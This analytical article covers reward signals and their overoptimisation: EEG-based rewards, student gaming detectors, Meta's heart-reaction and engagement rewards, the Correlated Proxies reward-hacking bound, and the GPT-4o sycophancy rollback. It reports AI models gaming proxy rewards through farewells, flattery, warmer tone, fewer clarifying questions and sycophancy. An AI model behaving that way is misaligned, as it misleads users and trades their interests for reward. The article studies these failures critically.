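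Brain recordings also raise privacy concerns. People decide whether to give a rating, but a brain recording may contain reactions they would rather keep to themselves, and later methods may extract information that nobody could read when they consented. Donoso sees such later extraction as a benefit, because old recordings could become more useful as neuroscience advances. He also calls for stronger consent and protection for freedom of thought.

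During training, a model would have to predict B most of the time. This would be a second reward model, open to the same overoptimisation as the first. Suppose an accurate answer has r = 2 and a predicted B of 0.3, while a pleasant but less accurate one has r = 1.8 and a predicted B of 0.9. At α = 0.5, the totals r + αB are 2.15 and 2.25, so adding the predicted brain signal ranks the less accurate answer higher. Donoso discusses at length how a model might overfit to a small set of brains, but not how a policy might exploit errors in the predicted signal.

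He presents the proposal as theory and doesn't claim to have shown that it works. The evidence he cites comes mostly from narrower tasks such as recognising images or moving robots, though he also mentions a recent study that used EEG to align a language model's outputs with people's preferences in image generation. He plans to start with existing models that predict brain activity, then add EEG to rating sessions, and collect larger datasets only if the early results are good.

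The first experiment should compare a model trained on ratings and brain data with one trained on ratings alone. Both should have the same budget, with the money saved on equipment for the second spent on more ratings. A third model should receive brain recordings matched to the wrong answers. If it improved as much as the first, the recordings' content couldn't be the reason. The researchers should also test the signal on annotators whose recordings weren't in the training data, because a decoder that fails on new people would need recalibrating for each new annotator. Finally, they should optimize a model for the predicted signal with increasing strength, show the resulting answers to new annotators in EEG caps or scanners, and ask other people to check the answers for accuracy.

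## Engagement detectors in tutoring software

Tutoring software in an ordinary classroom has no EEG data, so it has to infer a student's state of mind from its own log of answers, the pauses before them and hint requests. A run of quick wrong answers may mean that a student is bored, while a long pause followed by a hint request may mean confusion. Researchers call a model that makes these inferences a detector, and they train it on labels from people who watched the students or read the logs afterwards. The software can then change the exercise, explain a step again or show a message.

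Students adapt to the software too. Some guess rapidly until it accepts an answer, and others click through the hints until the last one gives the solution. Researchers call this gaming the system. It differs from feedback gaming because a person exploits the program. Baker's *Gaming the System* traces the first report to 1973, when students took computer lessons by teletype.

### How gaming distorts the estimate of knowledge

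To choose the next exercise, a tutor needs an estimate of what the student already knows. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, describe a widely used method, knowledge tracing, which predicts the next answer from the record of earlier ones. In the Bayesian version, K is the probability that the student knows a skill. After a correct answer, the tutor updates it to

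K′ = K(1 − s) / (K(1 − s) + (1 − K)g)

where s is the chance that someone who knows the skill slips, and g is the chance that someone who doesn't know it guesses right. The tutor then adds (1 − K′)t, where t is the chance of learning the skill from one exercise.

Suppose K starts at 0.3, with s = 0.1, g = 0.2 and t = 0.1. One correct answer raises the estimate to 0.69, a second to 0.92 and a third to 0.98. A tutor that moves students on at 0.95 would therefore pass someone who made three lucky guesses. Random clicking can also hide knowledge. One careless wrong answer lowers an estimate of 0.69 to 0.30, so the student gets more practice on something they can already do.

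Experts need a long time to label real gaming, so Liu and colleagues added simulated gaming to logs from 1,709 middle-school students and 59 high-school students. They then tested three kinds of knowledge-tracing model. Predictions tended to get worse, especially when the simulated students guessed at random. The results indicate which behaviour the models handle worst, but the harm in a real class depends on how much its students game and in what way.

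### Observing students in class

*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) measured real gaming by observing 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, as they learned to draw scatterplots with maths tutoring software. Two observers each watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, in an order they had fixed before the lesson, using peripheral vision so that students wouldn't notice. They made 563 observations, about eight per student, and sorted them into six categories, including working, chatting, doing nothing and gaming.

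Gaming took up 3% of the time, and the observers saw 24% of students do it at least once. A student who games 5% of the time would go unnoticed in eight short observations two times in three, so the true share of students who gamed was probably higher. Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008), in *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, put the share at 10% to 40% across the tutoring systems that researchers had studied.

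Students who gamed the software more scored lower on the post-test (r = −0.38). This correlation was about as strong as the one between pre-test and post-test scores (0.32), and it weakened only slightly after adjustment for prior knowledge and general achievement (−0.34). Lost time is unlikely to be the main reason, because off-task chatting took up nearly four times as much of the lesson as gaming, yet its correlation with post-test scores was weaker (−0.19) and not statistically significant.

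Some of the difference could still come from students who game because they are already struggling. All eight of the heaviest gamers had scored 17% or less on the first test. The researchers compared them with 24 students who had scored just as low but whom they never saw gaming.

| | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 heavy gamers | 8% | 44% |
| 24 students with similar first scores, never seen gaming | 7% | 68% |

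A 24-point gap is large, but with only eight heavy gamers it could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Matching students on first scores also doesn't control for other differences, such as how easily a student gives up. The researchers suspected that learned helplessness or caring more about finishing than understanding explained gaming better than lack of interest did.

Students who talked more to the teacher or a classmate about the maths also gamed the software more (r = 0.37) and scored lower afterwards (r = −0.24), perhaps because students who are stuck both talk and game more. Such talk looks like engagement, but a system that treated it as a sign of successful teaching would tend to be rewarded for confusing students.

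### Building and testing a gaming detector

In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts* (2005), Baker, Corbett and colleagues trained a detector to replace the observers. The observations showed what share of time each student spent gaming, but not which actions were gaming. The detector therefore estimated whether each action was gaming from 26 basic features, such as how long the action took and how often the student had got that skill wrong before. It then combined these estimates into a predicted share for each student, which the researchers compared with the observed share.

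Some students gamed the software and learned the material anyway. The researchers trained the detector to find only students who gamed and learned poorly, which helped it distinguish the two groups. They report its performance as A′, the probability that it correctly identifies which of two students is gaming when only one is. Random guessing would score 0.5, as with AUC.

| Training data | Test data | A′ |
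|---|---|---|
| 2003 students, scatterplots | Same students and lesson | 0.85 |
| 2003 students, scatterplots | 2004 students, scatterplots | 0.76 |
| 2004 students, scatterplots | Same students and lesson | 0.92 |
| 2004 students, scatterplots | 2003 students, scatterplots | 0.77 |
| 2004 students, scatterplots | 2004 students, geometry | 0.55 |
| 2004 students, geometry | 2004 students, scatterplots | 0.53 |
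| 2004 students, both lessons | 2003 students, scatterplots | 0.54 |

The detector worked fairly well on new students, even though the 2004 group gamed 88% more often than the 2003 group. It was hardly better than guessing on a new lesson. The observers had noticed no real difference in how students gamed the two lessons, but the logs differed. Gaming appeared as errors on pop-up menus and quick numerical answers in the scatterplot lesson, and more as bursts of brief hint requests in the geometry lesson. A detector trained on both lessons did well on the students it was trained on, but it failed on the 2003 group, where the detector trained on one lesson had scored 0.77.

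*Developing a Generalizable Detector of When Students Game the System* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2008) later reported a version that transferred to both new students and new lessons. But a detector that transfers in this sense can still lose its association with learning. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* (2022) applied a previously validated detector to experiments with an algebra tutor and found no association between detected gaming and how much students learned. The paper suggests that differences in context between and within the experimental conditions may be responsible.

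Lesson design is a large part of that context. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which features such as confusing toolbars and abstract hints accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as student traits such as interest in maths. In the 2005 detector study, too, how often a student gamed one lesson was only weakly related to how often they gamed the other (r = 0.22). A high gaming score may therefore be a better reason to fix the lesson than to label the student as a gamer.

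### Emotion detectors in different schools

The same problem arises when a detector of boredom or confusion is used in a different kind of school. Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *Population Validity for Educational Data Mining Models*, trained emotion detectors on middle-school students from mostly urban, suburban or rural areas of the north-eastern United States. Detectors trained on one group did not generalise to the others. Training on all three groups together helped, but the detectors still generalised better between urban and suburban students than to rural ones.

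Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion using data from 69,174 students who used an online maths platform for a school year. They grouped students by demographics and by how they typically used the platform. Detectors trained on one group worked about as well on the others, and separate detectors for each group were only slightly better than a single detector for everybody.

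The second study is far larger, but it doesn't overturn the first. Its groups weren't simply urban, suburban and rural, and students who use the same platform may produce similar logs wherever they live. Karumbaiah, Lan and colleagues (2021) also found that location can matter. They simulated building a concentration detector for a new school by starting with old data and then choosing which new students to label. Whether the old data helped depended on the method and on whether the new school was urban or suburban.

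A school that wants to use someone else's detector should check it against observations of its own students. This takes work because the logs contain no labels for boredom or gaming, so somebody has to add them. Liu and colleagues still describe consistent detection of gaming in new samples as an unsolved problem. They propose borrowing methods that find corrupted training data without labels, but unusual behaviour isn't always gaming, since a student who answers very quickly may know the material.

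### What students think about while gaming

Zhang and colleagues tested whether students who game a tutor have stopped thinking by asking ten university students to think aloud while they used a chemistry tutor. The researchers cut the logs into 117 clips of eight actions each, judged that 39 of them contained gaming, and compared what students said in clips with and without gaming.

Students often said more while gaming the system. They were more likely to be taking in information or noticing a mistake, but less likely to be making a plan. Zhang and colleagues interpret gaming as a poor way for students to manage their own learning, in which they react to the tutor's feedback instead of deciding what to do next. If so, prompting students to set a goal might help more than reprimanding them.

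This is a small study of paid adult volunteers, and a researcher prompted them whenever they fell silent for more than five seconds. Students in classrooms may behave differently. Baker recalls a colleague whose students stopped gaming in the laboratory as soon as she told them to, whereas students in class typically start again once the teacher walks away.

### When the tutor responds to gaming

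Baker's *Closing the Loop* reviews two ways designers have tried to reduce gaming. Making gaming harder seems to lead students to find new ways to game. Detecting gaming and responding to it has worked better. Baker cites four systems that reduced gaming this way, two of which also improved learning. These results are encouraging, but such systems take a long time to build and are hard to extend to new lessons.

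A tutor's response to gaming can also make its detector unreliable. Baker and colleagues saw students teach each other new gaming strategies, and they warn in the 2005 paper that a tutor must not give students a reason to learn how to fool the detector. If the tutor lectures anyone who makes several quick errors in a row, a student can avoid the lecture by waiting ten seconds between guesses. The detector would then report less gaming, even though the student would be learning no more than before.

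Baker's alternative is to remove the lesson features that lead students to game the tutor. Lessons redesigned this way don't react to gaming, so students have no detector to outwit. His group had compared tutor lessons on 79 possible differences and found a set of features that predicted much of the variation in gaming. It then began an experiment with lessons redesigned to avoid those features.

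### Using a detector as a reward

Most of this work uses detectors for analysis. Baker lists six research questions that the gaming detector helped to study, including why students game and whether engagement differs among urban, suburban and rural students. In the tutors that respond to gaming, the detector triggers help that designers have chosen. None of these studies used a detector's output as the reward for training a teaching policy, so they offer no direct evidence about how that would affect learning, though they do give some reasons to expect problems.

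Suppose a tutor has 30 minutes with a student and can use one of three policies. The first introduces a new skill with limited hints, and the student finishes 10 exercises with a 10% chance of learning the skill from each. The second gives instant answers, and the student games the system, finishing 30 exercises with a 2% chance of learning the skill from each. The third assigns 30 exercises on a skill the student has already mastered.

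| Policy | Exercises finished | Share of time gaming | Chance of learning something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| New skill, limited hints | 10 | 5% | 65% |
| New skill, instant answers | 30 | 40% | 45% |
| Familiar skill | 30 | 0% | 0% |

A reward for finished exercises can't distinguish between the last two policies and ranks the best one below both. A penalty for gaming favours the familiar skill, which teaches nothing. The numbers are invented, but in the 2004 study students who knew less did game more, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that very difficult material provokes gaming. A policy could therefore lower its gaming score by avoiding hard material. Rewarding talk is also risky because, if the pattern among the ten chemistry students is general, a language-model tutor trained to draw out long replies would get some of its reward from students who were gaming.

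Rewarding learning gains is closer to what a school wants, but the tutor has to measure them. If it uses the knowledge estimate, it can raise the estimate without teaching. In the earlier example, K is 0.3 and g, the assumed chance that a guess is right, is 0.2. For a student who doesn't know the skill, a question with five options would lower the estimate to 0.26 on average. A true-or-false question would raise it to 0.42, because half the guesses are right, unless the tutor adjusts g for the format. A policy trained to raise the estimate would therefore learn to ask true-or-false questions.

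A separate test, like the one in the 2004 study where students had to draw a scatterplot themselves, is much harder to pass by guessing. But students took that test only once, after two class periods, so a policy trained on it would get one score per student, making it hard to tell which of its many hints and exercises had helped.

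## Emoji reactions and engagement models in Meta's chatbots

A chatbot with millions of users collects far more feedback than a classroom tutor, even though users explicitly react to very few of its replies. Meta has published accounts of two attempts to learn from such feedback. In one, it rewarded its general assistant, Meta AI, for heart emojis from users. In the other, it trained AI characters to be engaging, with paid annotators' judgements as the main reward and user signals as a supplement.

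### A model that predicts hearts

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that about 0.1% of replies get one. They chose hearts as their signal because hearts are clearly positive, Meta's scale makes up for their rarity, and people who give them tend to return. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But people who like a chatbot from the start may both give hearts and return, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts causes users to return.

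To build the reward model, the researchers assembled a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label for whether the reply got a heart. Only about 0.1% of examples would have had a heart at the natural rate, so the researchers raised the share with hearts to 10%. They then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict the label.

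These labels are harder to learn from than comparisons, because each heart comes from a different conversation and may reflect the user's mood or an earlier reply. Han and colleagues tested part of this problem on a public dataset of paired answers. They kept one answer from each pair, labelled it good or bad, and trained a model on the results. This model was only 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than a model trained on the pairs. But the labels came from comparisons, so the test didn't cover differences in how users give feedback.

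On 5,000 conversations from after the training period, the heart model had an AUC of 0.85. The same people could appear in both periods, so this did not test the model only on new users. The model could also score well by recognising conversations in which someone had already said thank you, whatever the chatbot replied.

A second test avoids that problem. The researchers took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to earn hearts, and had each answer the same 10,000 prompts. Because the prompts were the same, any difference in scores had to come from the replies. They then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts in its A/B test, and the correlation was 0.95. Ten versions is a small sample, but even the lower end of a conventional 95% confidence interval would be about 0.80. This is strong evidence that the model can predict which of two versions will get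 more hearts before either is released to the public.

### Training the chatbot to earn hearts

The team next used the predicted chance of a heart as a reward for a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3. Two other reward models, both based on annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The chatbot learned from the highest-scoring of four replies to each prompt, a method called best-of-n, with a KL penalty. Choosing the best of four is mild selection, but the team repeated it over about 10,000 steps.

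In the A/B test that followed, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% interval | | +0.7% to +18.7% | +18.7% to +37.4% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

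The gains raise the number of hearts per million replies from 1,000 to about 1,097 and 1,280. The intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but some users send many prompts and give hearts freely, so the true margins are probably wider. The smaller gain is only just significant (p = 0.034) and might not be after correcting for this, while the larger one almost certainly would be.

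Both gains are tiny in absolute terms. A rise of 28% adds 0.028 percentage points to the share of replies with a heart. Even if hearts caused people to return, the regression on new users implies this increase would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Users evidently liked some of these changes, but the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone.

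The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. People often give a heart to end a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to get one. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and the high-scoring reply says it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, the user types gibberish several times, and the version with the largest heart reward says goodbye each time.

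These farewells can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. At weight 0.3, "bye" appeared in an additional 2.1% of replies. If each of those replies was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would account for about 2 of the 28 points. The general change in tone probably contributed more, and a drop in follow-up questions may have too. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many, which leaves the user with a finished answer to react to but makes it harder for the chatbot to find out what they need.

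The chatbot became moderately less helpful by the annotators' standard. The helpfulness model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the gap of 0.25 at weight 0.3 means that annotators would choose the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. At weight 0.1, they would choose it about 52% of the time. Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness at weight 0.3 as 16%, but a percentage change means little on a scale with an arbitrary zero.

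Safety also declined slightly. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the heart model gave low scores even to correct refusals. Filtering such examples out of its training data made little difference, and the team relied on the safety reward to compensate. For the farewells, the team suggests counting predicted hearts only when a reply is also helpful enough, instead of adding the two scores, so that a fond goodbye can't make up for an unhelpful reply.

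### What a correlation of 0.95 leaves out

Predicted hearts correlated with actual hearts across ten versions, and training did not clearly weaken that correlation. The average predicted score rose by 18% and 33%, and actual hearts by 10% and 28%, a difference within the margin of error. The link between hearts and good replies did weaken. Han and colleagues had found that predicted hearts and helpfulness were generally correlated, but helpfulness fell when they put more weight on hearts. Some of that fall may have come from dividing the training effort among more goals.

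The ten versions also can't show what happens when training changes something that hardly varied among them. If they all said goodbye about equally often, for instance, they could not reveal whether rewarding farewells would be harmful.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build this problem into their definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some original policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the original policy. In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars share a simulated road with human drivers. When all the cars drive as people normally do, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys. Self-driving cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the slip roads, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind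 them waited indefinitely. The true reward, based on total commuting time, became about 25 times worse.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much a correlation guarantees:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the original policy, and r is the correlation under that policy. χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the original's, and it grows quickly when the new policy favours behaviour that was rare under the original.

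Suppose r = 0.95 and proxy scores are normally distributed. If a chatbot gives only the kinds of reply that used to score in the top 10%, the proxy gain is 1.75 and χ² is 9, so the true gain is at least 0.86. If it gives only the top 1%, the proxy gain is 2.67 and χ² is 99, and the lower bound on the true gain falls to −0.47. The replies would probably still be better than before, but the correlation no longer guarantees it. A flaw found in only one reply in a hundred barely changes the correlation, but if training concentrates on those replies, every reply may have the flaw.

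The 0.95 for hearts offers even less protection, because it compares averages for whole versions, which smooth out most of the noise in individual replies, and because it is about hearts rather than the value of a reply.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a penalty based on χ² instead of the usual KL penalty, because it rises faster when a policy produces outputs that were very unlikely under the original policy. They tested it on a language model, using a "gold" reward model for the true scores, as Gao and colleagues had done. The original policy scored 16.37, and training on the proxy with no penalty lowered this to 9.16. At the best penalty strength, the KL penalty gave 16.81 and the χ² penalty 16.94. The researchers could identify that strength only because they had the true scores, so a company that can't measure value couldn't choose it this way.

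### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta's other project concerned characters that people design and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of which Meta released after the public launch in July 2024. The stated goal was engagement, which the team measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is roughly the average share of days on which a user takes part. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who take part.

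Depth can rise without anyone chatting more. If half of all users send 40 messages each and the other half send 4 each, the average is 22. If all the light users leave, the average rises to 40. The two measures therefore need to be read together.

Engagement over a week can't serve directly as the reward for a single reply, so the team trained reward models as proxies. The main one learned from paid annotators' choices of the more engaging reply in each pair. Smaller models predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. Nie and colleagues prioritised the annotators' judgements because they could control the quality of that data, whereas these user signals remained noisy after extensive filtering.

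The team ran a seven-day A/B test on each new version. It also calculated a win rate, the share of prompts for which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's. It did this for conversations with ordinary users and for internal ones with contractors, researchers and content specialists.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Breadth | Depth |
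|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues state that seven of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth, but by their own figures only six did, because version 8 slightly lowered breadth. Only four of those six had gains on both measures that were clearly larger than chance. Even so, the process usually worked, and the chatbots' behaviour also improved in some respects. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

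Some of the engagement gains came from pictures rather than the reward models. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, and in a separate test this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, which equals the version's whole gain. Version 10 let the chatbot add pictures without being asked, and the researchers call this the main reason for its gain.

### How version 12 failed

Before version 12's A/B test, the reward model scored version 12's replies above version 11's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, the highest win rate of any version. On internal traffic, the win rate was only 43.7%, so version 12 was worse than version 11 by that measure.

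The A/B test supported the internal figure. Breadth was essentially unchanged (up 0.05%, with a margin of error of about half a point either way), while depth fell by 2.9%, with an interval from −5.6% to −0.2%. The loss was small, but it followed the 25 November 2024 release, whose training had raised the proxy more than ever.

The win rate on user traffic and the gain in breadth correlate at about 0.85 across the other seven versions in the table. Adding version 12 lowers the correlation to 0.50. Someone who had checked the win rate against past results would have had good reason to trust it, much as Han and colleagues had good reason to trust their heart model.

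Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's training overfitted to the reward model. The chatbot had moved to kinds of reply for which the reward model had too little data to score reliably, which is extremal Goodhart. Other results in the paper make this plausible, because they suggest that both conversation data and reward models go out of date quickly. A reward model trained on annotators' judgements up to September 2024 matched their judgements 72.5% of the time on finished conversations from that month's batch, but only 57% on October's. On live chats, its agreement with annotators fell from 61% to 50%, no better than guessing. In a controlled comparison, training on prompts from the latest version's conversations produced 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from earlier versions.

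The researchers also mention version 12's heavy use of emojis. Their appendix doesn't support this well, since it lists emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies and 20.2% of version 10's. However, the researchers' remark and the appendix figures may be based on different prompts.

Afterwards the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally near 60%, and to treat a large gap between the user and internal figures as a warning. The paper says that versions 13 to 15 kept to this, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic. Version 14 also had the largest gain in breadth, and version 11 did well with a win rate of 66.5%, so a strict 65% ceiling would have blocked two of the best releases. The gap is better at distinguishing the failed version 12, where it was 27 points, from the other versions, where it was at most 11. But with only one failure to learn from, either rule could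 be wrong.

### What part user signals played

Version 12's win rate of 70.7% came from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. Annotators, rather than users, judged the conversations described as "user traffic", so the paper's results for version 12 don't prove that chatbots shouldn't learn from user signals.

Nie and colleagues describe their reward as a combination of the annotator-based model and models of user signals. They also cite the failure of "the V12 experiment" as one reason they stopped using user-signal models directly in reinforcement learning. This suggests that such models were part of version 12's reward, but they never say so outright or give the models' weight. They also don't compare version 12 with an otherwise identical version trained without those models. The episode shows more clearly that a reward based on paid annotators can also be overoptimised.

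### Four biases in chat feedback

The better evidence against rewarding user signals directly is a set of biases that the team found in the models trained on them.

Feedback often comes late. If someone asks for help planning a holiday, a good chatbot may first ask about dates and budget. Users tend not to react to that question, but give a thumbs-up to the itinerary that follows. Training on these reactions favors long answers over clarifying questions, even when the question made the answer possible. The loss of follow-up questions in Han and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern.

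People also often give a thumbs-up when they say thank you or good night, and flattery is common at that point. As a result, the model gives high scores to flattery and farewells. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

The balance of positive and negative feedback also differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose the two uses receive equal amounts of feedback, of which 75% is positive for role-play and 50% for images. A model that predicted feedback from the use alone, ignoring the quality of the reply, would have an AUC of 0.63. If such a model became the reward, the chatbot could raise its score by making ordinary replies sound more like role-play.

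Finally, the earlier conversation can determine the reaction. A user who has been delighted for ten minutes may give a thumbs-up to a dull reply, so the model learns to predict a thumbs-up from signs of delight in the preceding turns. Candidate replies to a prompt share the same preceding turns, so this part of the score can't help choose between them. The choice depends on what the model has learned about the reply itself, which may be little even if its overall accuracy is high.

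Correcting the reward doesn't always solve the problem, because a chatbot also imitates the conversation it is continuing. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so that using emojis couldn't raise the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They now also clean up the style of the conversations they train on.

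### Selecting data instead of setting the reward

The team kept two user-signal models, one predicting whether the user would continue the conversation and the other predicting a thumbs-up, and used them to help select training data through rejection sampling. An existing version of the chatbot generates several replies to each prompt, and the highest-scoring one (best-of-n) joins the training data if its score is high enough. The next version learns to imitate these replies.

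A biased score does less damage here than in reinforcement learning because it can only pick from replies an existing model has already written. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot keeps changing in response to the score and can start producing replies that no earlier version would have given. The user-signal models are also only one part of the ranking, so a reply they score too highly still has to rate well on the annotators' scale.

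However, choosing the best of several replies can still amplify a bias. Han and colleagues also trained their model this way, and repeated selection was enough to produce the farewells. Each new version of Meta's model helps write the replies used to train the next, so a small bias could build up in the same way, but more slowly. The small number of selection rounds and the checks between them guard against this.

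Continuing a conversation is also an ambiguous signal. It partly offsets the bias towards endings, because users have little reason to continue after a farewell. But a bad answer can also prompt users to continue, to complain about it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) finds that most negative feedback in chats follows an unsatisfying answer. Training on such feedback improved results on one benchmark, MTBench, but not on a harder one.

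### Annotators, users and welfare

Han and colleagues argue that companies should learn from users because annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and annotators' judgements may not match the public's goals and values. Their A/B test gives this some support. At weight 0.3, people gave more hearts to a version that the annotator-based model scored as less helpful. If users wanted exactly what annotators want, the two measures should have moved together. But hearts record a warm reaction to one moment and helpfulness covers much more, so the same person could give a heart to a cheerful reply and still agree that another was more useful.

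Annotators are noisy judges of engagement as well. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same pairs of replies. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised the reward model's accuracy from 67% to only 71%. When a single annotator's choice served as the answer, accuracy stayed near 60% despite training. The team still trusted these judgements more than users' own reactions, and used real users mainly to test the finished product. This seems sensible, because user behaviour is easy to exploit when it becomes the reward, but can still expose a bad reward in an A/B test, as it did with version 12.

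The test can only detect effects on what it measures, though. Han and colleagues counted heart reactions, and Nie and colleagues counted use. Their checks on helpfulness and safety matter, but neither team measured whether people were better off after talking to the chatbot. Having annotators choose the more engaging reply doesn't measure that either.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured appeal and well-being separately. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1, the model also used for Meta's characters, to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings and talked about themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for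 four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

People rated relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but no more helpful. The advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. If it shrank steadily, a one-week test would have shown an advantage of about 10 points, more than twice what remained at the end of the month. Meta's seven-day tests may overstate the lasting appeal of a warmer chatbot for the same reason.

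People grew more attached to the chatbots even as the appeal faded. Their sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and it rose faster with relationship-seeking versions. Four weeks of daily use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Appeal and attachment were both highest for moderately warm versions, so a company that optimised for appeal would have a reason to stop adding warmth before its chatbot became cloying, but it would still end up close to the level of warmth that produces the most attachment.

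Kirk and colleagues did not train a chatbot on hearts or engagement, and finding no benefit isn't evidence of harm. Their results are relevant because the heart reward also made replies warmer and had its largest effects in companionship and relationship support. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people. That association could also arise because people whose friendships are already fading turn to chatbots more. Meta could check for harm with the A/B tests it already runs, by keeping some users on the older version for several months and asking random samples of both groups about their mood and time with friends.

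## Thumbs-up data in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta A/B tested its heart reward, while OpenAI used a similar signal in a general release of ChatGPT. Users can mark ChatGPT's replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and an April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model added a reward based on these marks. The new version was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

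### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post from 2 May, says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Staff monitored early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from earlier that week.

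Users disagree about sycophantic chatbots. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which examines users' posts about the chatbot ChatGPT, includes complaints that ChatGPT's praise had become meaningless because it would validate any position. Other users defended its behaviour or valued it as an accessible form of therapy.

### How much the thumbs signal contributed

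OpenAI's reward combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. OpenAI wrote in its second post that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

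OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before combining them, which can hide a problem that appears only in combination. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's score by 0.08. The honest reply still leads by 0.12 after any one change, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.04, and training starts to favour it.

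OpenAI called its explanation of the update's sycophancy an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post reports an experiment that trained the update with and without the thumbs reward, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed. Researchers have rewarded models for simulated users' approval in controlled experiments, but only OpenAI could run the equivalent test on this update.

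In its first post, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and mentions thumbs data as a normal part of training, whereas in the second it describes an additional reward, based on that data, that the update introduced. Both could be true if OpenAI had already used the data in some other way.

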